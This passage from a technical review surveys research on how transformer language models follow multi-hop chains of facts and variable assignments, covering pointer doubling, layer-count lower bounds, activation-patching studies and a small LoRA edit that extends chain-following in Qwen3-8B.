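One of the templates is also ambiguous. Its two facts are that a city is in a state and that the state is part of a country, and its question is where the city is located. The state would be a correct answer, but the scoring accepts only the country. This ambiguity can't explain the halving, which also occurred on the other topics.

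### What fine-tuning changes

If Llama 2 is just short of the abrupt change, a little training should trigger it. A model that has learned the sequential query should also handle any number of distractors, because the lookups from A to B and from B to C stay the same however many other chains are in the prompt. Guo and colleagues therefore predicted that training with one distractor would be enough for prompts with several.

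The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts that each contained the relevant chain and one distractor chain. Training ran for 1,000 steps with four prompts per step, or about four passes through the set. Afterwards the model gave the right answer a high probability, even with five chains in the prompt.

This result supports the prediction and rules out any trick that works only for choosing between two chains. It doesn't show that the model uses the sequential query, since pointer doubling would carry over to more distractors just as well. All the evidence about Llama 2 is behavioural, because Guo and colleagues compare its answers before and after training but don't locate the mechanism inside it. The most important unknown for the dispute about late layers is where the second lookup happens. It might be in layer 8 or layer 28, and at the final position or at the token C.

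The speed of the change suggests Llama 2 already had most of the necessary parts. Heads that copy the previous token and heads that look for a match are useful for many other kinds of text, and a few thousand examples may be enough to connect them.

Results for three other models were more mixed. With one distractor, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved much like Llama 2. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the right answer a higher probability, while OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the two stronger models are close to the abrupt change. That seems doubtful, because the change took up a small part of the small model's training, and it would be a coincidence for two finished models to have stopped in the middle of it. They may instead combine guessing with some partly reliable way of following the link.

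### The same failure in newer models

More recent work also finds this weakness in models other than Llama 2. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text each. In one test, the model is given the birth years of three people, then told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and must name the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

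Most of the models stayed near that figure. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The standard transformer of that size scored 60.6% on the MMLU exam, so it wasn't weak in general.

The smallest of these models has 24 layers, eight times as many as the network that Guo and colleagues trained to near-perfect accuracy, so a shortage of layers can't be the reason. Real names and sentences are harder to handle than single symbols in fixed positions, but the main difference is probably the training. The small network was trained only on two-hop questions, whereas ordinary text seems to give a model little reason to learn to answer them in a single pass.

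An earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), gives the exact format of the test. The birth years come before the statements that link the names, the reverse of the order Guo and colleagues used. By the time the model reads that one person was born in the same year as another, the prompt has already supplied the year. The model could fetch the year at that point and store it in the linking sentence, so that the question would need only one lookup. Most models still failed. Their low scores therefore show that the models don't reliably link the two facts by any route, but not that late layers in particular are unable to go back to the prompt.

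Allen-Zhu recommends including two-hop examples early in training, arguing that such skills can be hard to add to a finished model. The rapid fine-tuning of Llama 2 seems to be evidence against this, but a thousand prompts of one kind may teach a model to handle that kind of prompt without giving it a general ability to link facts.

By contrast, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o can combine two invented facts without writing out any steps if both are in the same prompt. This needn't conflict with the failures, because when a prompt contains a single chain, a model can often get the answer by picking the only name of the right kind, as Llama 2 may have done before the prompt included distractors. High accuracy is stronger evidence that a model combined the facts the further it is above the rate for guessing among all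 the suitable names in the prompt.

### Heads that find the bridge

*Read the Route* (2026), a paper on finding documents for a language model to read, gives some evidence that a handful of attention heads in the middle layers of a larger model identify the entity that a description refers to, such as the person meant by "the performer of Imagine". The test used 304 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, each with two relevant passages and four distractors. Disabling these heads cut accuracy from 40.1% to 19.7% on questions that only describe the bridge entity. That drop was 11.5 percentage points larger than the drop on questions that name the bridge (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 19.1).

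That is causal evidence, which the tests on Llama 2 lack, and it concerns the first hop. But the heads don't necessarily get the bridge from the passages. In a separate test, the correct name didn't appear in the context, so the model must have drawn on knowledge stored in its weights. Disabling the heads in that test still lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 48.5%.

The experiment also doesn't show what the model does with the bridge after finding it. Any lookup that uses the bridge has to happen in the layers above those middle-layer heads, where early aggregation predicts little further reading from the context. Blocking attention to the second passage in those later layers, while leaving the heads intact, could test for that lookup directly.

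## Chains of pointers and the number of layers they require

A two-hop question takes three layers whether the final position makes both lookups itself or the context tokens join the two facts beforehand. A longer chain needs one more layer for every extra hop if the final position makes one lookup per layer, but if all positions join their links in parallel, each extra layer doubles the distance they can cover. This parallel method is called pointer doubling. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) worked out how many layers it needs and trained small transformers that seem to use it.

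### Hopping through a string

Their k-hop task uses strings of letters. A hop from a letter goes back to the last earlier occurrence of the same letter and then moves one place to the right. If $X_i$ is the letter at position $i$, a hop from $i$ leads to

$$\mathrm{find}(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i \,\}$$

and $k$ hops apply this rule $k$ times. If the letter hasn't occurred before, the chain ends without an answer. The model must give the letter that $k$ hops lead to, and it must do so for every position in the string.

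Sanford and colleagues illustrate the task with the string "baebcabebdea".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| One hop leads to | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |

The last letter is an "a". The previous "a" is at position 6, and a "b" follows it at position 7, so one hop gives "b". The previous "b" is at position 4, and a "c" follows it, so two hops give "c". No "c" occurs earlier, so three hops have no answer. The "e" at position 11 starts a longer chain that passes through positions 9, 8 and 4 and reaches the "a" at position 2 after four hops.

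Each pair of neighbouring letters works like a fact such as "Ann's boss is Bea". Every hop goes backwards in the text, so the facts needed later in the chain appear earlier. In the running example, the text would be "Bea's boss is Cy. Ann's boss is Bea."

### Pointer doubling

Here is how a model can cover the four hops from position 11 in four layers.

- In layer 1, every position copies the letter to its left.
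- In layer 2, every position looks for the most recent position whose left neighbour matches its own letter, and stores a pointer to it. Position 11 now points to 9, position 9 to 8, position 8 to 4, and position 4 to 2.
- In layer 3, every position goes where its pointer leads and copies the pointer it finds there. Position 11 goes to 9 and copies the pointer to 8, so it has covered two hops. Meanwhile, position 8 goes to 4 and copies the pointer to 2.
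- In layer 4, position 11 goes to 8 and copies the pointer to 2. It has now covered four hops, and the letter at position 2 is the answer.

A fifth layer would extend the reach to eight hops and a sixth to sixteen. Sanford and colleagues prove that, in general, $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops. The model needs only one attention head per layer, and its vectors don't have to get longer as the string or the chain grows, although the numbers in them must become slowly more precise as the string gets longer.

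| Hops | Layers with one lookup per layer | Layers with pointer doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

When $k$ isn't a power of two, each position keeps an extra pointer that combines jumps of different lengths, such as one hop and four hops for $k = 5$. The published proof seems to undercount the layers in this case. Its formula gives three layers for three hops, but after three layers the construction has covered only two hops. A fourth layer can add the third hop. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down therefore fixes the proof and adds at most one layer.

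### What small models learn

Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of about 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Each input began with the number of hops, from 0 to 16. The basic models had four heads per layer and vectors of length 128, and they trained for 100,000 steps with 32 new strings per step.

| Layers | Hops the model handled with little error |
|---|---|
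| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | up to 2 |
| 4 | up to 4 |
| 5 | up to 8 |
| 6 | up to 16, the most they tested |

With one lookup per layer, six layers would cover only five hops, so the deeper models must use a faster method. The thresholds also fit the rounded-up formula better than the published one, which would allow three layers to handle three hops and five layers to handle fifteen. This doesn't prove the rounded-up formula is right, since a model can fail to learn something that its architecture allows.

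The attention maps suggest that the faster method is close to pointer doubling. In the construction, a position attends to places 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away in layers 2 to 6. In a six-layer model working on a 16-hop string, Sanford and colleagues found heads that closely matched distances of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. Averaging over ten strings gave a similar pattern. A four-layer model had no heads beyond layer 2 that clearly matched any long jump. It got 61% of its 16-hop answers wrong, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing among four letters.

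This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't disable the heads or patch their outputs. Doubling both the number of heads and the length of the vectors helped about as much as adding a layer. Even the basic models' vectors were longer than the strings, which may have let the models store much of the string at a single position and compute part of the answer there.

With only 1,000 training strings, the six-layer model learned a different method for three hops. Heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 all attended one hop back. Every position seems to repeatedly copy what the position one hop away has just received, so the answer moves one hop closer with each layer. This is as slow as the sequential query that Guo and colleagues observed, but the final position keeps attending to the same place while the information there changes.

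The training task may influence which method a model learns. Guo and colleagues asked one question at the end of each sequence, while Sanford and colleagues required an answer at every position, which rewards a model for building links throughout the sequence. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

### Why rounds are hard to save

A two-player game shows how removing one round of communication can greatly increase the number of bits required. Alice and Bob each hold a table of $n$ numbers. Alice's first entry gives the position of an entry in Bob's table, that entry gives a position in Alice's table, and so on for $k$ steps. If they can take $k$ turns, they need to send only one number per turn, or about $k \log_2 n$ bits in total. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) prove in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* that with one turn fewer and Alice speaking first,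 the players need at least on the order of $n/k + k$ bits. For tables of a million entries and ten steps, that means about 200 bits with ten turns and at least on the order of 100,000 with nine.

A transformer layer is also a round of communication. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies this idea to a single layer, using a prompt that lists the values of two functions, $f$ and $g$, and asks for $f(g(x))$. In the proof, Faye holds $f$, Grace holds $g$ and Xavier holds $x$. Each attention head passes Xavier a weighted average, so everything Faye contributes has to fit into a few numbers per head. The proof gives Xavier $g(x)$ at the start, but the obstacle is that Faye has to choose her numbers without knowing it. For Xavier to find $f(g(x))$ whatever $g(x)$ is, those numbers would have to describe nearly all of $f$, which takes about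 10,000 bits for a table of 1,000 random values. A layer of fixed size must therefore make mistakes once the table is large enough.

A larger layer could carry more of the table, but size can't always make up for having too few heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that one attention layer with $k$ heads and no MLP can't solve the $(k+1)$-hop task, no matter how long its vectors are or how precise its numbers are. The proof for one head and two hops needs only four strings.

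| String | Answer two hops from the final "?" |
|---|---|
| a 0 b 1 ? a ? | 0 |
| a 1 b 0 ? a ? | 1 |
| a 0 b 1 ? b ? | 1 |
| a 1 b 0 ? b ? | 0 |

With a single head, the model's preference for "0" over "1" has the same sign as a sum with one term per token. Part of this sum, $u$, depends only on how the string begins, and another part, $v$, depends only on whether the sixth token is "a" or "b". The rest is the same for all four strings. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the values of $u$ for strings that begin "a 0" and "a 1", and $c$ is the constant rest, the sums for the two strings whose answer is "0" add up to

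$$(u_0 + v_a + c) + (u_1 + v_b + c)$$

and those for the two strings whose answer is "1" add up to

$$(u_1 + v_a + c) + (u_0 + v_b + c)$$

These totals are equal. One head can't get all four answers right, because that would require the first total to be zero or more and the second to be negative. With $k$ heads, the corresponding expression contains products of $k$ terms, which can capture how up to $k$ tokens interact, but $k+1$ hops can make the answer depend on $k+1$ separate choices at once. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how many heads are enough. The known solutions need a number that grows exponentially with the number of hops.

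This theorem covers only one-layer models. For deeper models, Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound that assumes an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that when many machines with little memory exchange messages in rounds, the number of rounds they need to tell a single ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$ points grows at least in proportion to $\log N$. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines could simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, and that a k-hop question can encode the ring problem. A transformer that solved long chains with too few layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

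The bound also requires that the number of hops, $k$, grow as a power of the string's length, no faster than its square root, and that the number of heads times the length of the vectors grow more slowly than $k$. Depth must then grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. The bound concerns only the rate of growth, so it doesn't rule out a five-layer model that solves 16 hops.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) reach a related result in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. A transformer can decide whether two points in a graph are connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but under standard conjectures no fixed depth is enough.

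Parallel computation makes such short solutions possible. Sanford and colleagues also prove that a recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another, needs either $k$ layers or a width on the order of $N/k^6$ for the k-hop task.

### Which position has to do the reading

Lower bounds on depth count rounds of communication between positions. They don't imply that the final position must reread the context, and a model can use most of its rounds to combine facts at the context tokens.

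Pointer doubling, as Sanford and colleagues describe it, includes late rereading. On a 16-hop question, the final position has covered eight hops by layer 5, and in layer 6 it uses that result to find the token with a pointer to the end of the chain. A small change avoids this by having the token one hop away from the final position collect the remaining fifteen hops first. The final position then looks for the most recent token whose left neighbour matches its own letter and reads the answer there. This takes at most one more layer.

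The final position still reads from the context in the last layer, because the answer isn't available earlier. But it could have used the question alone to work out where to read. Blocking late attention would still make this model fail, but replacing Bea with Dee at the final position wouldn't redirect it, because that position never holds an intermediate result. The relay learned from 1,000 strings seems to be a trained example of this, because its final position keeps reading from the token one hop away.

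### When joining in advance is blocked

Context tokens can join facts whatever their order in the prompt, but the order affects how much those tokens have to store. Suppose forty people report to Bea. If "Bea's boss is Cy" comes first, each later sentence of the form "Ann's boss is Bea" can fetch Cy and store that one name. If "Bea's boss is Cy" comes last, the token "Cy" has to store a marker for each of the forty people, because the question might be about any of them. Sanford and colleagues describe a construction where one token can be found under up to $Q$ addresses, but the length of its vector has to grow roughly in proportion to $Q \log N$. A wide model might manage this for forty people and fail for forty thousand. If it fails, the final position has to find Bea first and then return to the context for Cy, unless other tokens after the facts have room to join them. In the prompts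 that Guo and colleagues used, no symbol belonged to two chains, so this problem couldn't arise.

Putting the question at the start of the prompt would remove the need for later layers to return to the context. If the prompt begins by asking for Ann's boss's boss, the model can mark the token "Bea" in Ann's sentence as relevant and carry that mark to "Cy" when it appears, without preparing for questions about anyone else.

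It also matters when the model receives the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues put it at the start of each string, so every position could use it. If the prompt specifies thirteen hops only at the end, the context positions can still have computed jumps of one, two, four and eight hops. But unless they have also stored the answer for every possible distance, the final position has to combine jumps of eight, four and one, and it can't start a new jump until it has found where the last one ended.

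Preparing answers at the context tokens becomes much harder when the question also specifies the relation for each hop. Suppose a prompt lists every person's boss, landlord, doctor and seven other contacts, and ends with the question "Who is the doctor of the landlord of Ann's boss?" With ten relations and three hops, there are 1,000 possible questions starting from each person. The context tokens would have to store the answers to all of them, whereas three lookups at the final position could find the one required.

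Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a theorem about a task of this kind. The prompt contains tables for functions $z_1$ to $z_L$, with the one that is applied last written first. A starting value $i_0$ follows, and the question, a list of numbers $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, comes at the very end. The answer is $i_L$, where

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \qquad i_3 = z_3(w_2, i_2), \quad \ldots$$

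From the second hop onwards, each lookup needs both the result so far and a new number from the question. Chen and colleagues prove that a causally masked transformer with $L$ layers can't do this when

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the precision in bits and $n$ the length of the prompt. The result doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, although it covers only depths that are very small compared with the length of the prompt. One more layer makes the task easy, and a model of very modest size can then solve it.

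Without the causal mask, a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ is enough, because the tables can use the question's numbers to discard the entries that don't apply, then join the remaining links by doubling. With the mask, the position of the question matters much more, because only the question's own tokens can combine its numbers with the tables' contents. Unless the model is large enough to prepare the alternatives, those tokens have to return to the tables with the results they have found so far. This result comes closer than the other theorems to showing that late rereading is necessary, although an earlier token in the question could do some of the rereading in place of the final one.

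The theorem establishes that no model of fixed size can handle such prompts at every length with only $L$ layers. Its inequality doesn't constrain real models in practice. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and the product of head count, dimension and precision is far larger in any working transformer.

Even when a model must reread the context, it can do so in its lower layers. At one hop per layer, a chain would need about twenty hops before its last lookup had to fall in the final third of a 32-layer model. The constructions behind these counts let each layer do any amount of computation at a single position, whereas trained models probably spread a hop over several layers. Their lookups may therefore reach the upper layers with much shorter chains, though experiments are needed to determine how short.

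## Variable assignments in short programs

A short program can pose a multi-hop question using only letters and numbers. For example, a model might be given "a = 7; b = a; c = b; x = 3" and asked for the value of c. Finding the answer, 7, takes three hops: c to b, b to a, and a to 7. The assignment to x is a distractor. In another program, c may equal 3 or not appear at all, so the model can't recall its value from the weights and has to find it in the prompt.

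In a program, a variable must have a value before another line can use it. As the model processes each line, it can therefore copy the value from the earlier line that line refers to, so it could solve the task without rereading the context in its later layers.

RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024), a benchmark for long prompts, includes a variable-tracking test. Such a test shows how often a model answers correctly, but not which layers follow the chain of assignments.

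### One lookup in two steps

Even a single lookup takes two attention steps, because the token for a value doesn't carry its variable's name until a layer adds it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in a transformer trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the model's weights to zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest versions) so that each part connects to few others and a person can follow the connections.

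In one task, a program sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. When the name appears again, the model must follow it with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the token that holds the value. Later in the program, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query to find that token and retrieve the type.

Gao and colleagues believe this based on inspecting the circuit, so the two heads' roles are less certain than the circuit's importance. Across their tasks, the circuits still worked when the rest of the model was disabled, and removing them severely impaired the full model.

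The head in layer 6 depends on what layer 4 wrote at the value's token, but its query is only the variable's name, which was available from the start. That dependence isn't enough to make this late rereading, because the final position hasn't computed anything that determines where the head attends.

### A small model that passes the number along

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a last line that names the variable whose value the model must find. The chain of assignments that determines this value takes one to four hops, each equally often, and ends in a single digit. The other lines form distractor chains. Some branch off the relevant chain and end in the same digit, so only the independent ones lead to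 a wrong answer.

The model went through three phases. In the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, it scored about 56%, mostly by giving the number on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line had a number. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. From step 34,000 onward, accuracy rose from 56% to 99%, and it ended above 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases. The sudden improvements resemble the change from guessing to lookup in the symbol task of Guo and colleagues.

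Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the fully trained model finds a variable's value. They patched in activations from a run in which the relevant chain started with a different number.

When the answer isn't on the first two lines, the number moves down the chain from one right-hand side to the next. One head in layer 6 carries out the first step, with a smaller contribution from a head in layer 7. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 are mainly responsible for the second and third steps, and the head in layer 8 contributes to both. By layer 10 the number has reached the variable named in the last line, and three heads in layer 11 move it to the colon after that variable, where the model answers.

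The upper layers of this model clearly read the context. This reading happens late because the number takes several layers to reach the line that the question points to. But each line, including the last, already contains the variable name needed to find its predecessor. So the upper layers probably read the context without rereading it, at least on chains of up to three hops.

Four-hop programs are harder to interpret. The model answers them almost perfectly, yet the patching signal disappears after the second line of the chain. Several positions might carry the number jointly, so that replacing any one of them has little effect. Or the model might follow the remaining links at the last line and then retrieve the number from an earlier line, which would be late rereading. Changing the number can't distinguish these two explanations, but redirecting a link between two variables could.

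Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the values of all variables from the state at the end of each line. The best probe recovered the complete set only 8.9% of the time, and they suggest that the model tracks just the relevant variables. That seems unlikely, because the causal mask prevents the assignments from receiving information about the question. It's more plausible that each value is kept at the line that assigns it, where the patching found it.

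The model still uses the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer is on line 1, the number usually reaches the final colon within the first two layers, and the model uses the general method only where the shortcut would fail. As a result, on programs of unfamiliar length (fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines), accuracy drops sharply if the answer is on line 1 but stays high if it comes later.

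The model also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, again as long as the answer wasn't in the first lines. A 12-layer model that followed one line per layer couldn't finish a 13-hop chain. The model might follow more than one line per layer, but long chains also leave less room for distractors. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three other lines, which would make guessing much easier.

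### Attention to earlier lines in Pythia

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) looked for the same kind of link-following in Pythia-1.4B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its developers published many intermediate versions from training. Zhao and Du used short chains in code ("a = 42; b = a") and in English ("The Alpha is the Bravo"). They picked the attention head that attended most to the correct predecessor in the finished model, then examined it at training steps 1,000, 20,000 and 143,000.

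On the English chains, each name attended to the one before it at all three points. By the last step, the head also attended more to the start of the chain, which Zhao and Du interpret as the model combining several hops. On code, the pattern developed later and stayed weaker.

The attention maps don't show whether the answers depend on the head, because nobody blocked or changed it to find out. In the code example, each line refers to the line directly before it, so a head that attends to the nearest earlier variable would look the same as one that follows links. The extra attention to the start could also be unrelated to the chain, because many heads put spare attention on the first token of a text. Since the head was the best one at the end of training, the maps would not show any other head that did the same thing earlier in training.

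The paper does include an ablation, but it uses other models and a simpler task, filling in a missing variable name. Disabling the eight heads that most strongly link a variable's use to its definition lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Python from 33.5% to 26.5%, while disabling eight random heads lowered it to 29.5%.

### Large models follow a few lines

In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested much longer chains on 13 base models, which have not been further trained as assistants. Each chain assigns a noun to one variable and then copies it to others, as in "K = apple", "B = K", "D = B". The prompt ends by asking for the output of "print (D)". In the main survey, each program mixed three chains of equal length. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the three nouns, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

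| Model | Layers | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | 5 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 99% | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 100% | 98% | 83% | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 36% |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 100% | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 34% |

Jin and colleagues define a model's reach as the longest chain it follows with at least 80% accuracy, interpolating between the tested lengths. Reach varied from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 292 billion parameters, had a reach of 4.0 lines, and its accuracy was close to chance at eight lines.

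A lack of layers can't explain this. OLMo-3-7B has half as many layers as OLMo-3-32B but the same reach of about 2.6 lines. The six-layer transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on strings handled 16 hops. All these figures are for answers given as the very next token.

### The noun arrives last

The short chains that these models do follow provide some of the clearest evidence of late rereading. Jin and colleagues used patching on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B to find when the end of the prompt receives the links between variables and, separately, when it receives the noun.

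To test the links between variables, they redirected one assignment to another chain, which changed the answer. They then restored the original state at one position and layer and measured how much this recovered the original answer. Up to about layer 20, restoring the state at the redirected variable worked best. By about layer 24, most of the effect had moved to the question at the end. They repeated the test after replacing the noun at the root of the chain. This time the effect stayed at the noun's token until about layer 32, whether the chain had one line or four.

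Between layers 24 and 32 of Qwen3-8B, the state at the end of the prompt determines which noun the model will give but doesn't yet contain the noun. The model has to retrieve it from the prompt, using what it worked out in the middle layers. This evidence comes close to the swap experiment needed for a convincing counterexample to early aggregation, although it combines two separate measurements. In 12 of the 13 models, the final position got the noun only in the last quarter of the layers, where Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results on capitals suggest a model can do without the prompt.

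Qwen3-8B copies the noun at about the same layer when there is only one line to read, so the number of hops doesn't explain why the copying happens so late. On single-hop questions, He and colleagues also found late copying in this model. The task doesn't require late copying either, since the small model that Wu and colleagues trained moves the number itself down the chain.

The search for the right chain ends early. When Jin and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the linking lines in the layers where it normally occurs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on two-line chains fell from 99% to 76%. Accuracy fell even more for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Blocking the same attention in the layers between those and the late copying changed accuracy by at most two points in all three models. The late layers of these models retrieve a word from the context but hardly follow links any more.

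### A small edit before layer 14

Jin and colleagues then inserted one small trained step into Qwen3-8B and left all the model's own weights as they were. Just before layer 14 (counting from zero), it replaces the vector $h$ at every token with

$$h \leftarrow s\,h + BA\,h$$

Here $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in $h$ to eight, $B$ expands those eight to 4,096 again, and $s$ is a single number that stayed very close to one. This is a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large model by training few numbers, in this case 65,537, or under 0.01% of the model's size. The step handles each token separately, so it can't itself move information between tokens.

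They trained it for 1,200 steps on batches of 16 programs, each with two chains of up to 20 lines, and penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In the results below, an answer counts as correct only if the right noun is the model's top choice among all tokens.

| Programs | Model | 4 lines | 8 lines | 16 lines | 24 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, grouped by depth | unedited | 57.5% | 44.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
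| | edited | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Two chains, randomly interleaved | unedited | 60% | 44% | 21.5% | 17% |
| | edited | 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 76.5% |
| Three chains, grouped by depth | unedited | 48.5% | 15.5% | 8% | not tested |
| | edited | 97% | 83.5% | 58% | not tested |

The jump from 15.5% to 99% overstates how much better the model follows links. Picking one of the two nouns at random would give 50%, so the unedited model often doesn't answer with either of them. As a control, Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of step at layer 26. The model learned to answer with one of the nouns but chose between them almost at random, getting 54.5% correct at 24 lines. The remaining gain of more than 40 points comes from following the chain.

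Moving the edit from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the model's reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2, and from 21.8 to 6.5 in a second training run. Layer 21 and the fourteen layers after it still run after the later edit, but the edit did not make them start following a chain. Before testing four further models, the researchers registered a rule for predicting the last useful layer for the edit from the unedited model. Its predictions were close enough in three of the four. Across all nine models tested, though, it did no better than a rule they found afterwards, which always predicts 48% of the model's depth.

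A version trained on chains of up to 40 lines reached 50 lines. When it was trained to run layers 14 to 22 two more times, its accuracy on 64-line chains rose from 34% to 92%. The effect was larger in Ouro-1.4B, which runs the same 24 layers several times in a row. Without the edit, extra rounds barely helped, and its reach stayed below three lines. With an edit before layer 6 in every round, it reached 60 lines after four rounds and at least 160 after eight. More rounds eventually reduced accuracy, and at 12 rounds the model got only 91% of four-line chains right.

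Similar edits, trained separately for each task, also helped with facts in English. On questions about invented people and places with two to five hops, they raised Qwen3-8B's score from 41.2% to 97.4%. On MuSiQue, with the relevant paragraphs supplied, an edit at layer 6 raised the score from 52.9% to 64.3%, while one at layer 30 made no clear difference. But adding one fixed vector at layer 14 raised the MuSiQue score by 7.8 points, nearly as much as the trained edit at the same layer (9.3 points), so the improvement on MuSiQue may have a simpler cause than longer chains of lookups.

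### How the lines find each other

The edit mostly changes what happens at the program's own lines. Jin and colleagues trained a linear readout to identify which chain each line belongs to from the model's state at that line. In the unedited Qwen3-8B, the readout worked only for the first four lines of a chain. With the edit, it worked for five lines after layer 16, nine after layer 20 and all sixteen after layer 22. The result began to appear in the state at the question only then.

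A plausible account of the steps goes like this.

- Each line attends to the line that defines its variable, the parent line, and picks up the name on that line's right-hand side.
- With that name it can find a line further up the chain, and pick up more names there.
- When it reaches a line that already carries the identity of its chain, it copies that identity.

A line's attention covers a distance of two lines in layers 16 to 18 and seven lines in layer 22. This growth is faster than one lookup per layer, but the distance increases by one or two lines at a time rather than doubling, as it would in pointer doubling.

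Experiments that blocked attention support the account. When the researchers blocked attention to parent lines in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on six-, eight- and twelve-line chains fell to between 48% and 55%, about chance. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when they blocked the corresponding lines of the other chain, or blocked the parent lines after layer 22. The evidence for the names is weaker. Probe accuracy fell from 41% for names three lines up to 14% for names seven lines up, though chance would be 3%.

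The edited model uses intermediate results to determine where to read next, but it does this at the context tokens, in the middle layers. Training and applying the edit only at the program's tokens preserved the full gain, while an edit only at the question added just two to four lines. Most of the improvement therefore comes from lines joining their links before they are needed to answer the question, rather than from the final position rereading the prompt more often.

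### Unused or newly taught

Jin and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already taught the models this ability and that the edit makes it accessible. They have good evidence that the edit relies on something learned earlier, because attention heads that the training left unchanged move all the information between tokens. In Ouro, editing only the first round was enough for the unedited later rounds to continue the chain to about 25 lines.

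The most direct evidence that the edit does not supply the whole skill comes from intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B. With the same training procedure, the edited versions had a reach of about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 10.2 after 84 billion and 23.7 after 336 billion, while the unedited versions all stayed below two. An edit that supplied the whole skill should have worked about as well on the earliest version. Once edited, that version could already look up single lines with 99% accuracy, so it lacked the ability to follow a link.

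This doesn't show that the model already had a complete but unused routine for long chains. Before the edit, the Ouro heads that later read far up the chain attended almost exclusively to parent lines, if they attended to any. The edit also affects how fast the routine runs. When the researchers trained edits for one, two or four rounds, the model covered 12.5, 4.4 and 1.9 lines respectively in the first round. If the edit only switched on an existing routine, the speed would presumably be the same each time. Training on about 19,000 programs with correct answers is also enough to teach the model something, even if the edit consists of only 65,537 numbers.

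The pretrained model seems to have heads that find a parent line and middle layers that can repeat this lookup, while the edit's training arranges them so that the lookups continue. Llama 2's rapid improvement after fine-tuning on a thousand two-hop prompts is consistent with this. The edit also helps with a different notation. A version trained on three-chain programs of up to five lines raised accuracy from 0% to 94% on five-line chains written as "B means the same as A", though some of that gain probably again comes from answering in the right form.

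A suitable prompt might bring out the long routine if the model has it but doesn't use it. Jin and colleagues tried this with Ouro by putting four solved programs before the question. The examples taught the model the form of the answer and raised its accuracy on one-line programs from 3% to 100%, but it still couldn't follow chains of more than 3.3 lines.

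## Stories about what characters believe

When Qwen3-8B follows a short program, it determines which noun to retrieve at the end of the prompt several layers before it retrieves the noun itself. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay when a model processes stories about what characters believe. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and used activation patching to find out what each token contributes at each layer.

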